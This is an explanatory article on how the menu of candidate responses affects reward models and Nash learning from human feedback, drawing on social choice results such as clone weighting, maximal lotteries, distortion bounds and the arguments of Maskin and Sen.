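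Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if each annotator's valuation changes at most in proportion to distance in the feature space. In their proof, the permitted distance scales with the square of the tolerated change in scores, so halving that change requires a copy four times as close. The proof doesn't establish how close two real paragraphs must be.

The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, counting a win over an isolated response more than a win over one of many near-copies. In the table of romance, art and food, food and its copy split the weight that food had alone, so the averages are the same as before the copy was added.

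One can also read the method as an estimate of what training would learn if annotators had compared every pair of possible responses. It fills in the missing comparisons by treating each unseen response as if it were the nearest one on the menu. If the menu already covers the region evenly, every response has the same weight and the method matches the standard fit. Otherwise, it weights responses to represent an even spread over the region the developer chose, rather than how often a language model happened to produce each kind. The result still depends on a set of alternatives, but the developer chooses that set openly.

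### The Paris study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and to simulate the three groups of annotators. Each comparison paired two descriptions with randomly drawn topics, and a simulated annotator chose one. A second data set, built the same way, added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to about half. Each data set had 1,000 comparisons.

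The researchers then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results of 20 training runs. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after restaurants were added. Under the weighted fit, the average rewards stayed roughly the same and romance remained first.

This shows that the weights can work with real text and a reward model that never sees the topic labels. It also goes beyond the theorem, which assumes many comparisons of every pair, because each description appeared in only one comparison. But the study used a single prompt and simulated annotators whose tastes formed a majority cycle, and the researchers told GPT-4o mini which topic to write about. They note that ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct groups, and that the study doesn't show how often near-copies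 cause problems in practice.

The choice of region is also somewhat arbitrary. The main test used a cube in a space with up to 1,500 dimensions, and the researchers acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. Romance also stayed first when they used a smaller region around the observed descriptions.

### The padded answer again

Suppose the weights treat the balanced and padded answers as near-copies, giving each a weight of 1/4 and the direct answer 1/2. The weighted average win rates are then:

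- Balanced: (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.4) = 0.575
- Direct: (1/4 × 0.6) + (1/4 × 0.6) + (1/2 × 0.5) = 0.55
- Padded: (1/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/2 × 0.4) = 0.325

The balanced answer still wins after weighting, but its lead falls from 0.067 to 0.025. Without the padded answer, the direct answer would lead by 0.10.

The robustness theorem doesn't apply because the padded answer isn't an approximate clone as Procaccia and colleagues define it. If annotators valued the padded and balanced answers almost equally, they would choose between them almost evenly, but all five prefer the balanced one. With an even split, the direct answer would lead by 0.55 to 0.45 whether or not the padded answer was included.

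The two answers are still clones in Tideman's sense, because clones can differ in quality by any amount as long as no other option ranks between them. A developer worried about long-winded copies therefore can't assume that a guarantee for one kind of clone also holds for the other.

The balanced answer wins whenever the padded answer's weight exceeds 0.2, regardless of how the other two answers split the rest. The winner can therefore depend on how weight is split between a near-copy and its original. In the square, the near-copy got 94% of the pair's combined weight because it lay between the corner and most of the remaining space. Here, the padded and balanced answers share half the total weight. If the padded answer got 94% of that half, the balanced answer would lead by 0.135. If it got only 6%, the direct answer would lead by 0.085.

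### How should near-copies share their weight?

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize the method for dividing weight so unevenly. Moving the near-copy in the square from (0.9, 1) to (0.99, 1) would cut the corner's weight from 0.025 to 0.0025. If the two points became identical, each would suddenly have a weight of 0.1875. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that someone tampering with the data could place near-copies that take almost all the weight from the originals.

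They propose drawing a ball around each item, dividing every point in a ball equally among the items whose balls contain it, and averaging the resulting weights over balls of different sizes. This gives near-copies similar weights, and with *n* items none gets less than 1/*n*² of the total. They designed the method mainly to weight benchmark tasks so that several similar ones don't dominate the result.

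Berriaud and Wattenhofer conclude that a weighting can't always treat symmetric items equally, give near-copies similar weights and keep a cluster's total weight steady. Suppose one response stands alone and three near-copies of each other form a cluster far from it. Each side should have half the weight, so that adding copies doesn't change the balance. If the three copies are equally far apart, each gets 1/6 by symmetry. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count almost as one, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. The weights can stay this unequal however small the cluster becomes, even though all three responses are then nearly identical.

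Their method doesn't keep the total steady, because a new copy can change the weights of other items within a chosen distance. For training a reward model, a steady total seems more important as long as annotators value the copies alike, because it then hardly matters which copy gets the weight. Neither method is safe when the copies differ in value. An equal split would give the padded answer a weight of about 1/4, which is enough for the balanced answer to win.

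### Learning which responses people value together

Another approach gives up Luce's axiom and learns which responses tend to appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the correlated probit. The model assumes that the values a random annotator assigns to the responses follow a joint normal distribution, with an average μ for each response and a correlation for each pair. The annotator picks the response with the highest value. "Cat" and "feline" would have a correlation close to 1, so the model could predict that they share supporters. Like the nested logit, it can represent the similarity effect, but nobody has to sort the responses into groups beforehand.

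The difficulty is learning the correlations. Under this model, the share of annotators who prefer *i* to *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / *s*ᵢⱼ),

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A higher correlation makes *s*ᵢⱼ smaller. But a lopsided vote could mean either that the averages are far apart or that the difference varies little between annotators. Three responses produce three such shares, while the model has four unknowns even after one fixes the zero point and the unit of value. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise results, however many votes the developer collects.

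In Xu and colleagues' population of dog and cat lovers, people split 50–50 between any two of the words "dog", "cat" and "feline". The same would happen in a population whose opinions of the three words were unrelated and equally favorable. Asking people for their favorite of the three distinguishes the two populations, because "dog" gets half the picks in the first and a third in the second.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices among three responses are enough to determine all the averages and correlations. Together with pairwise results, these choices give the probability of each of the six possible rankings of three responses. The chance of the ranking *i*, *j*, *k* is the chance that *j* beats *k* minus the chance that *j* is the favorite of all three. The proof first recovers the model for each set of three, then joins the sets through the pairs they share. Xu and colleagues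 found that choices from longer menus can lead to errors in a Bradley–Terry reward model, but the same choices contain the information needed to fit a model with correlations.

The data requirement is a serious obstacle. The number of observations must grow roughly with the square of the number of responses, and the researchers prove that no method can do much better. Their guarantee also assumes that every possible ranking of any three responses has at least some minimum probability. Near-copies make some rankings very rare, since few people would put "dog" between "cat" and "feline". Halving the minimum probability multiplies the theorem's data requirement by more than 16 million. The true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem's guarantee is weakest for near-copies.

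In the experiments, each model was given a person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. The logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer menus, has no correlations to learn from that ranking.

| Data | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on choices among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages and strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
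| Sushi, each person ranked every option | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Correlations made a large difference in the simulation, where every option was equally popular on average, but on the real data the gain over the logit was at most about two percentage points. Training the probit on pairs gave worse predictions than ignoring correlations, probably because the model learned correlations that didn't exist.

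None of these data sets contains chatbot responses. Individual chatbot responses rarely appear often enough for a developer to estimate a separate correlation for each pair, so a reward model would have to infer correlations from the text. Some of the film experiments did this using embeddings, and they matched the logit's accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

Pairwise votes hide other differences too. Procaccia and colleagues describe two populations in which a third of the votes go to *a* and two thirds to *b*. In one, everyone leans toward *b* with 2-to-1 odds. In the other, half of the people almost always choose *b* and the rest lean toward *a*. In this second population, *b*'s average advantage can be arbitrarily large without changing the votes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly proves that anonymous pairwise votes reveal which way a population leans but not some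 finer facts about its disagreement. Neither weighting responses nor collecting more votes of the same kind can supply that information.

### When a small difference matters

Both the weighting methods and a correlated model that reads text need a measure of similarity, and a bad measure can hide differences that people care about. Two answers about a medicine may be identical except that one gives the dose as 5 milligrams and the other as 50. Many measures would score them as very similar, although one could injure someone.

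The weighted fit gives the least weight to comparisons between near-duplicates, where such a difference is easiest to see. Suppose ten near-identical answers share half of the total weight equally, and one very different answer has the other half. A comparison between two of the ten gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, while a comparison between one of them and the very different answer gets 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. If the reward model could score every answer independently, the answer with the safe dose would still rank higher, provided annotators always preferred it. But a real reward model computes scores from features, and the two answers have almost the same features, so the direct comparisons between them may be its best evidence about the dose.

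Votes between related models on Chatbot Arena were unexpectedly decisive, which is another reason not to take shared wording as proof of indifference. Bakshi and colleagues found that similarity in wording predicted those votes better than similarity in meaning did, although their evidence concerns whole models rather than single answers.

A developer can check a similarity measure before using it by asking annotators to compare responses that it rates as close. If they split almost evenly between two such responses, and rate both about the same against other responses, discounting the pair loses little. If they consistently prefer one, the measure misses a difference that matters to them. The balanced and padded answers would fail this check, because all five annotators preferred the balanced one.

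## Does choosing by head-to-head contests remove the dependence?

Weighting near-copies leaves the balanced answer ahead, because it still gets credit for beating the padded answer five to nothing. Under maximal lotteries, which several methods for training language models aim at, a response gets no credit for beating a weak rival by a wide margin. All that matters is whether any rival can beat it. Adding the padded answer then doesn't make the direct answer lose, but the result can still depend on the menu in other ways.

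### The margin game

The margin *M*ᵢⱼ is the number of annotators who prefer response *i* to response *j*, minus the number who prefer *j* to *i*. These are the margins among the five annotators.

| Response | Against direct | Against balanced | Against padded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Balanced | −1 | 0 | +5 | +4 |
| Padded | −1 | −5 | 0 | −6 |

The Borda count orders the responses by the totals, so the +5 puts the balanced answer first.

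Now imagine that two players each secretly name a response, and the first player wins the margin of their response over the other player's. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) calls this kind of contest the Condorcet game. A player may also choose at random, naming response *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Those probabilities are a maximal lottery if

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *M*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every response *j*,

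which means that no choice by the opponent makes the player lose on average. If both players use a maximal lottery, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the game is at a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and a computer can find it quickly for a short list of options.

The direct answer beats every other answer head-to-head, so the maximal lottery gives it a probability of one. Deleting the padded answer's row and column doesn't change that. The +5 has no effect because a sensible opponent never names the padded answer. More generally, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability whenever one exists.

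A developer can sometimes get the same result from an ordinary reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks responses by their Copeland scores, the number of contests each one wins. The direct answer wins two contests, the balanced answer wins one and the padded answer wins none.

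This shortcut fails when majority preferences form a cycle. Among Ana, Bob and Carla's three colors, red, blue and green each win one contest. Suppose someone adds navy, and all three people rank it immediately below blue. Red and blue now win two contests each, while green and navy win one each. Adding a copy of blue has moved green from a tie with red and blue to a position behind them.

### Which options can a developer remove?

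Removing an option that has zero probability in a maximal lottery leaves that lottery maximal, because it already did not lose, on average, to any of the remaining options. Except in special cases such as exact ties, it is also still the only maximal lottery.

Removing an option that had a positive probability of being chosen can greatly change the probabilities of the others. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, each color is chosen with probability one third, but if blue is removed, green is chosen with certainty.

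The cycle needn't be so symmetrical. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) describes 100 delegates who compare four budget proposals. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery gives C a probability of two thirds, A and B one sixth each, and D zero. (When three options form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.) Removing D leaves these probabilities unchanged. But removing A as well makes the maximal lottery produce a rank reversal, because B then gets all the probability, although C had been four times as likely.

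The same thing can happen when an option is added. Adding blue to a menu of red and green raises red's probability from zero to one third. Maximal lotteries therefore violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and picks that voter's favorite, satisfies regularity. That rule would give the direct answer a 60% chance and the balanced answer 40%, with or without the padded one. But it never picks a response that everyone ranks second, and pairwise votes don't reveal each voter's favorite, which it needs.

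According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), maximal lotteries satisfy composition consistency, which is stronger than independence of clones. A set of clones gets the same total probability that a single option would get in its place, and a vote among the clones alone decides how they share it. When we add navy to red, blue and green, the original three colors keep one third each and navy gets nothing.

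### How Brandl and Brandt get around Arrow

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives, which seems to contradict the reversals above. They rely on a theorem by Brandl and Brandt in which the options are whole lotteries. The group prefers one lottery to another if a random annotator, shown a response drawn from each, is more likely to prefer the response from the first.

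Arrow's condition then requires the group's ranking of two lotteries over red and green to depend only on how people compare such lotteries. Opinions about blue can't affect the ranking, because neither lottery can produce blue.

Menu independence also holds in this form. If the group chooses a lottery from a large menu, it must still choose that lottery from any smaller menu where it remains available. A lottery that gives blue one third is not available once blue is removed, so the condition does not restrict which lottery replaces it. The reversal between B and C is consistent with the theorem for the same reason.

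Brandl and Brandt avoid Arrow's theorem by dropping the requirement that the group's preferences form a ranking. The group still prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red. But because it can mix the colors, there is always some lottery that nothing beats. They prove that with five or more options, and under some technical assumptions, choosing maximal lotteries is the only rule that treats everyone alike and meets Arrow's independence and unanimity conditions.

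The theorem also requires each person to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the response they like better, no matter how much better they like it. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people choose roughly this way. But if A is only slightly clearer than B, and C is dangerous, most people would presumably choose B.

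### Training a policy to play the game

A prompt has too many possible answers for anyone to write out a table of all their margins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike any Bradley–Terry reward model, a preference model can reproduce all three results from the padded-answer example (60%, 60% and 100%).

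The goal of Nash learning is a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

A response's chance of winning is one half plus half its margin per voter, so this game has the same equilibria as the margin game. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery even when some annotators are indifferent, provided those annotators pick each response equally often. An annotator who tends to pick the first response when indifferent would violate this condition, so the developer has to randomize the order of the responses.

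Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model hardly depends on which responses the developer sampled. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, whatever other pairs are in the data. Even under those conditions, a reward model's scores depend on the whole mix of pairs. With limited data, a preference model will be less accurate on unusual pairs.

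In each training step, the policy writes one response, an opponent writes another, and the preference model estimates the chance that the policy's response is preferred. If that chance, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, is above one half, the update makes the response more likely, and if it is below, less likely.

The choice of opponent matters. If the opponent is always the original model, the policy learns to maximize its average win rate against that model's responses. This is the Borda count again, with the original model's responses as the menu.

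In self-play, the opponent is the current policy. In the color cycle, a policy that always says red would learn to say green, then blue, then red again. The average of the policies over many rounds approaches the maximal lottery, but the latest policy may keep cycling. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent that blends the current policy with the original one. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, although the proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities, not a neural network.

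They tested training against these opponents on a summarization task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. A policy trained against a blend with a small weight on the original model beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained by pure self-play won 48.9% of the time, and one trained against the original model alone won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model, and the two models may differ in quality.

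Equilibria are also harder to learn than rewards. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the policy has to perform well against opponents that adapt to it, and that most theoretical work assumes the developer already knows everyone's preferences. The preference model's probability that *a* is preferred to *b* and its probability that *b* is preferred to *a* must also sum to one. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that several models in current use don't guarantee this symmetry. Without it, the policy may give responses from outside the top cycle.

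### The color experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran their color experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Besides the copy that switched from blue to red under standard RLHF, they trained one with a self-play method called SPO on the same sets of 2,048 simulated comparisons. The self-play copy answered blue nearly every time, whether or not green was an option.

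The setup helped the self-play copy, which looked up the recorded vote shares instead of learning a preference model and had no penalty for drifting from the original model. A tenth of each training batch was also drawn evenly from the three color words, so the policy kept trying all of them. The prompt changed along with the menu, naming two colors in one case and three in the other, but that was true for both methods. The experiment confirms the theory for one-word answers, but it doesn't test whether a learned preference model would protect long answers as well.

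### The original model's influence

Most developers keep the penalty for drifting. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalized game has a single equilibrium, which differs from that of the original game. If μ is the original policy and τ is the strength of the penalty, the trained policy satisfies

π(*y*) ∝ μ(*y*) e^(P(*y* beats π)/τ).

For the five annotators, this means that training changes the log-odds of the direct answer over the balanced one by

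(0.1 − 0.5 × *q*)/τ,

where *q* is the share of padded answers that the trained policy still gives. Training favors the balanced answer if *q* is above 20%. Under standard RLHF, the same threshold applies to the share of padded answers in the training data. Nash learning has the advantage here, because training itself makes padded answers rarer. But a strong penalty can keep them common enough to matter. The table assumes that the original policy gives every available answer equally often.

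| Penalty τ | Direct / balanced, without padded | Direct / balanced / padded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.1 | 73% / 27% | 64% / 31% / 5% |
| 1 | 52% / 48% | 36% / 37% / 27% |

In the last row, adding the padded answer reverses the order of the other two, just as it does under the Borda count.

The result also depends on how often the original model gave each answer. With a τ of 0.1 and no padded answer, training multiplies the odds of the direct answer by about 2.7. If the original model gave the balanced answer three times as often as the direct one, the balanced answer would still be more common after training. Standard RLHF similarly keeps the trained model close to the original.

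### When a bare majority takes everything

With a weak penalty, the direct answer gets nearly all the probability, even though two of the five annotators prefer the balanced answer. If one annotator in the majority switched to preferring the balanced answer, that answer would get nearly all the probability instead.

Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning suits a diverse population. In their example, the preferences of three nearly equal groups form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each of three responses about a third of the time. Small changes in the groups' sizes change those shares only slightly, but make an RLHF policy switch from one response to another. However, the equilibrium mixes responses only because of the cycle. When people disagree without forming a cycle, it always gives the majority's choice. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth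 transformation of the payoffs makes the policy match the population's mix of preferences exactly.

When majorities form a cycle, the outcome can also be sensitive to small changes, as *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) illustrates. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one vote, so the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. If one voter moves A from just below B to just above it, A's margin over B rises to three and C's probability rises to 60%, even though the same option still wins each head-to-head contest.

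One reply is that standard RLHF with a weak penalty also settles on one answer, which can depend on a padded copy. But the Borda count still has some merit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes it as favoring responses that most people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and others reject. In the padded-answer example, nobody ranks the balanced answer last, and a head-to-head rule does not take this into account.

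### How much average welfare can each method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by how well they serve people on average. Each user values every response between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(β × (value of *a* − value of *b*)).

A higher β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers.

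For maximal lotteries and Nash learning, the distortion is

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

If users pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is about 2.34, so the method guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average. No method can guarantee more if each user makes only one comparison. Without a drift penalty, standard RLHF has a distortion above 2.34 but at most about 5.5.

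Some loss is unavoidable because votes are a poor measure of how much people care. Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that loves one response and a large majority that slightly prefers the rest, with the groups balanced so that every pair splits 50–50. The votes then don't identify the response with the highest average value. The loss is limited only because people who barely care choose almost at random. If they voted consistently for tiny preferences, the guaranteed limit on the loss would disappear.

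How the developer samples pairs matters much more for RLHF. The following numbers fit an example from a proof by Gölz and colleagues, again with a β of 4.6.

| Response | Value to 96% of users | Value to 4% of users | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose 99% of the sampled responses are C, so almost all the data are comparisons with C. B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C, because a few users strongly prefer it, and A wins 4.6%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 70% of users would choose A over B.

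This would be harmless if the policy could answer C, but the original model may almost never give C, and the drift penalty then keeps the policy from giving it more often. In that case, RLHF moves toward B, whose average value is about a fifth of A's. Nash learning moves toward A because it uses the direct contest between A and B. Gölz and colleagues point out that many copies of C would have the same effect as sampling C more often.

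In the general version of this example, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. It has no upper limit if the developer's choices of the two responses in each pair are correlated, for instance because particular responses are often paired. The worst cases occur only when the training data differ sharply from what the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the training data match the model's output.

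The guarantee for Nash learning holds however the developer samples pairs, as long as every pair sometimes appears and there is enough data. In the proof, halving the frequency of the rarest response requires about four times as many comparisons. A real preference model also has to predict preferences for pairs that no annotator has seen, and the theorem doesn't cover those predictions.

### Tests on full answers

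In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested a practical version of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each of three rounds, the model usually wrote five answers to a prompt. GPT-4o scored them alongside its own answer, and the researchers trained the model on pairs of answers whose scores differed clearly.

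Llama's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral's from 6.8% to 18.4%. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and judges tend to favor models trained on their own output. Each result comes from a single run. The answers also grew much longer, from about 1,400 characters to 7,500 for Mistral.

Tsai and colleagues stress that the practical method doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees. It gives each answer a single score, so the pairs it builds for a prompt can't form a cycle. GPT-4o scores all six answers together, so its score for one may depend on the others. The average score of GPT-4o's own answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26 out of 6 between Llama's first and third rounds. This could be because GPT-4o was comparing them with stronger answers, or because the prompts, which changed between rounds, became harder. The set of candidate answers affected what the model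 learned. In separate runs with Llama, removing GPT-4o's answers from the candidates lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, while varying the number of Llama's own answers from one to seven moved it by at most 2.1 points. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether changing the candidates reversed the order of any two answers.

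## What should a model learn when the menu changes the winner?

Even when a model is trained on pairwise comparisons, which of two responses wins can depend on a third. A developer who notices such a reversal has to decide what the model should learn from it. One can argue for ignoring the menu of responses, choosing it deliberately, learning from it, or training separately for different groups of people. Two cases help compare these options.

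In the padded-answer example, the added response gives the annotators no new information, and none of them changes their mind about the other two. In the other case, a user asks how to remove mold from bathroom tiles. The bleach answer recommends spraying them with bleach and then with vinegar. The baking-soda answer recommends scrubbing, which takes longer. Four of five annotators prefer the bleach answer. Someone then adds a rambling third response, which warns that bleach and vinegar together release chlorine gas. All five annotators now rightly prefer the baking-soda answer to the bleach answer. Arrow's condition allows this reversal because it requires the group's ranking of two responses to stay the same only when every annotator's ranking of them stays the same.

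None of the four answers handles both cases well by itself, because the two reversals have different causes.

### A score that ignores the menu

A chatbot can write any response to a prompt, so the few that annotators happened to compare have no special importance. The user normally sees only one response. It therefore seems natural to say that each response has its own value, which a reward model should estimate, and that if adding a third response reverses the ranking of the first two, the estimate is wrong. This view is most convincing when the third response is a near-copy of one of the others because, as Procaccia and colleagues point out, a near-copy adds little information about what annotators want. Their weighted fit discounts near-copies for this reason.

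In the padded-answer example, it seems wrong for the padded answer to affect the result, but the developer still has to work out which ranking is mistaken. A reward model trained on all three responses scores the balanced answer higher, and one trained without the padded answer scores the direct answer higher. Each model gives a response the same score regardless of the other options on the menu. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a reward model that learns from annotators who disagree as aggregating their preferences. The developer has to decide whether the score should represent the majority's choice, the average value to annotators or something else, and anonymous pairwise votes can't always reveal the average.

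A score can also be wrong when everyone agrees. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model can have the wrong target, even with unlimited data, if annotators pay more attention to some pairs than to others. Suppose that, after careful thought, everyone would value response A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The log-odds of each choice equal the difference in value multiplied by the attention annotators give the pair. They give full attention (1) to the pair B and C but little (0.1) to any pair that includes A, perhaps because A is long.

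| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52% | 55% | 54% |
| B | 48% | – | 73% | 60% |
| C | 45% | 27% | – | 36% |

Training ranks responses by average win rate, so it puts B above A, although everyone would prefer A on reflection. If the developer removes C, A comes first. The developer can't detect the problem from the votes alone, because many combinations of annotators' values and attention produce the same win rates, and would need other evidence, such as how long annotators spent on each pair.

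In the mold case, treating the reversal as an error could be dangerous. The bleach answer wins 80% of the votes from people who haven't read the warning and none from people who have. If a developer pools all the votes between the two answers, the bleach answer wins unless more than 37.5% of the votes come from people who have read the warning. A defender of the menu-free score can reply that the uninformed votes are the error. Mixing bleach and vinegar was dangerous before anyone mentioned it, so the baking-soda answer was better whatever else was on the menu. This reply seems right, but it requires the developer to know why the votes changed.

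### A menu chosen on purpose

If the result has to depend on some set of alternatives, the developer could choose that set deliberately. Maskin argues that such dependence can be desirable because the other options can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another.

In one of Maskin's examples, 45 of 100 voters rank three options *x*, *z*, *y*, and the other 55 rank them *y*, *x*, *z*. Under the Borda count, *x* beats *y* by 35 points. If the 45 voters instead rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, then *y* beats *x* by 10 points, although nobody has changed how they order *x* and *y*. Arrow's independence condition forbids this reversal, but Maskin thinks it is reasonable, because a voter who puts *z* between *x* and *y* probably sees a larger difference between *x* and *y*.

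To see why, suppose a voter values the three options at 10, 6 and 1, but an observer doesn't know which value belongs to which option. The gap between *x* and *y* is 9 if *z* ranks between them, 4 if *z* ranks last, and 5 if *z* ranks first. Whatever the three values are, the gap is largest when *z* is in the middle. So if every assignment of values to options is equally likely, the observer should expect a larger gap between two options when a third separates them.

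Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. The group's order of two options must stay the same as long as each person keeps them in the same order, with the same number of other options between them. This still rules out ordinary vote splitting. Suppose 40% of voters rank Donald Trump first, then John Kasich, then Marco Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality voting with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved him from first to last, Kasich would win. Maskin's condition forbids this change in the result because those voters rank Kasich directly above Trump both times.

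Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the weakened condition and several milder ones. The rule must work for any set of rankings, treat all voters alike and all options alike, respond when an option rises in someone's ranking, and not jump when opinions change slightly. It must also meet a condition about combining groups: if separate groups each arrive at the same ranking without ties, the top option must still come first when the groups combine. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, also starts from the weakened condition, and Maskin credits Gendler with a different rule for three options that meets every requirement except the one about combining groups. Maskin's proof treats voters as a continuum. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to a finite number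 of voters.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, gives another argument for the Borda count. It treats the theories as voters and gives more votes to the more probable ones. Becoming more confident in a theory shouldn't lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory, but this can happen under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner.

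The book's example also works with annotators. Sixteen annotators rank four responses from best to worst. Five rank them ABCD, three DABC, three DACB, four BCDA, and one CDBA. Under ranked pairs, D wins. Four more annotators then join, all ranking the responses CDBA, and the winner changes to B. The newcomers like B less than D, so they would have got a better result by not taking part. Under the Borda count, their arrival changes the winner from A to D, which they prefer to A.

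The padded-answer example shows the weakness of Maskin's defense. Maskin represents an absent candidate as one that everybody ranks last. Adding the padded answer moves it from last place to between the other two in two annotators' rankings, so the weakened condition allows the winner to change. But that position doesn't show how strongly those two annotators prefer the balanced answer to the direct one. The padded answer is a slightly worse copy of the balanced answer, so almost any ranking will place it just below the original. Anyone who prefers the balanced answer to the direct one, even slightly, will probably rank the padded answer between them. The Borda count treats this placement as evidence that the two annotators have stronger preferences than the other three.

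Maskin's inference assumes that an observer can't tell the options apart in advance. He defends this assumption for a rule that society adopts before it knows which options will arise. A developer often does know, because software can detect when two responses are nearly identical.

The developer can try to solve this by choosing a reference menu without near-copies. In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, the philosopher discusses a similar problem with the Borda count, which is very sensitive to how one divides up the options. His solution resembles the weighted fit, because it weights each option by how much of the space of possible options it represents. For a chatbot, the developer could keep a fixed, published set of varied responses to each kind of prompt and compare every new response with that set.

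The main objection to a reference menu is that whoever chooses it may also be choosing the winner. In the padded-answer example, the winner depends on what share of the menu is padded answers. Publishing the menu lets outsiders criticize the choice but doesn't show which choice is right. In the mold case, a carefully balanced menu might also leave out the one response that mentions chlorine gas, which would produce a stable preference for the bleach answer.

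### Learning from the menu itself

Sometimes it is sensible to choose differently from different menus. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the chooser's goals, values or norms.

In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so the guest politely takes nothing. With two apples, the guest would have taken one. Adding a second apple, which the guest doesn't take, reverses how the guest ranks the other two options, an apple and nothing. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake behaves similarly. The menu can also carry information. A person who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea may decide to go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because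 the offer of cocaine reveals something about the acquaintance.

Like the offer of cocaine, the warning about chlorine gas gives people a reason to reconsider an option they already had. A model that learned to ignore such changes to the menu would be ignoring good reasons. But in the mold case, the model needs to learn that mixing bleach with vinegar is dangerous. This is true even when no sampled response includes the warning, so the model doesn't need to learn a preference that depends on the menu.

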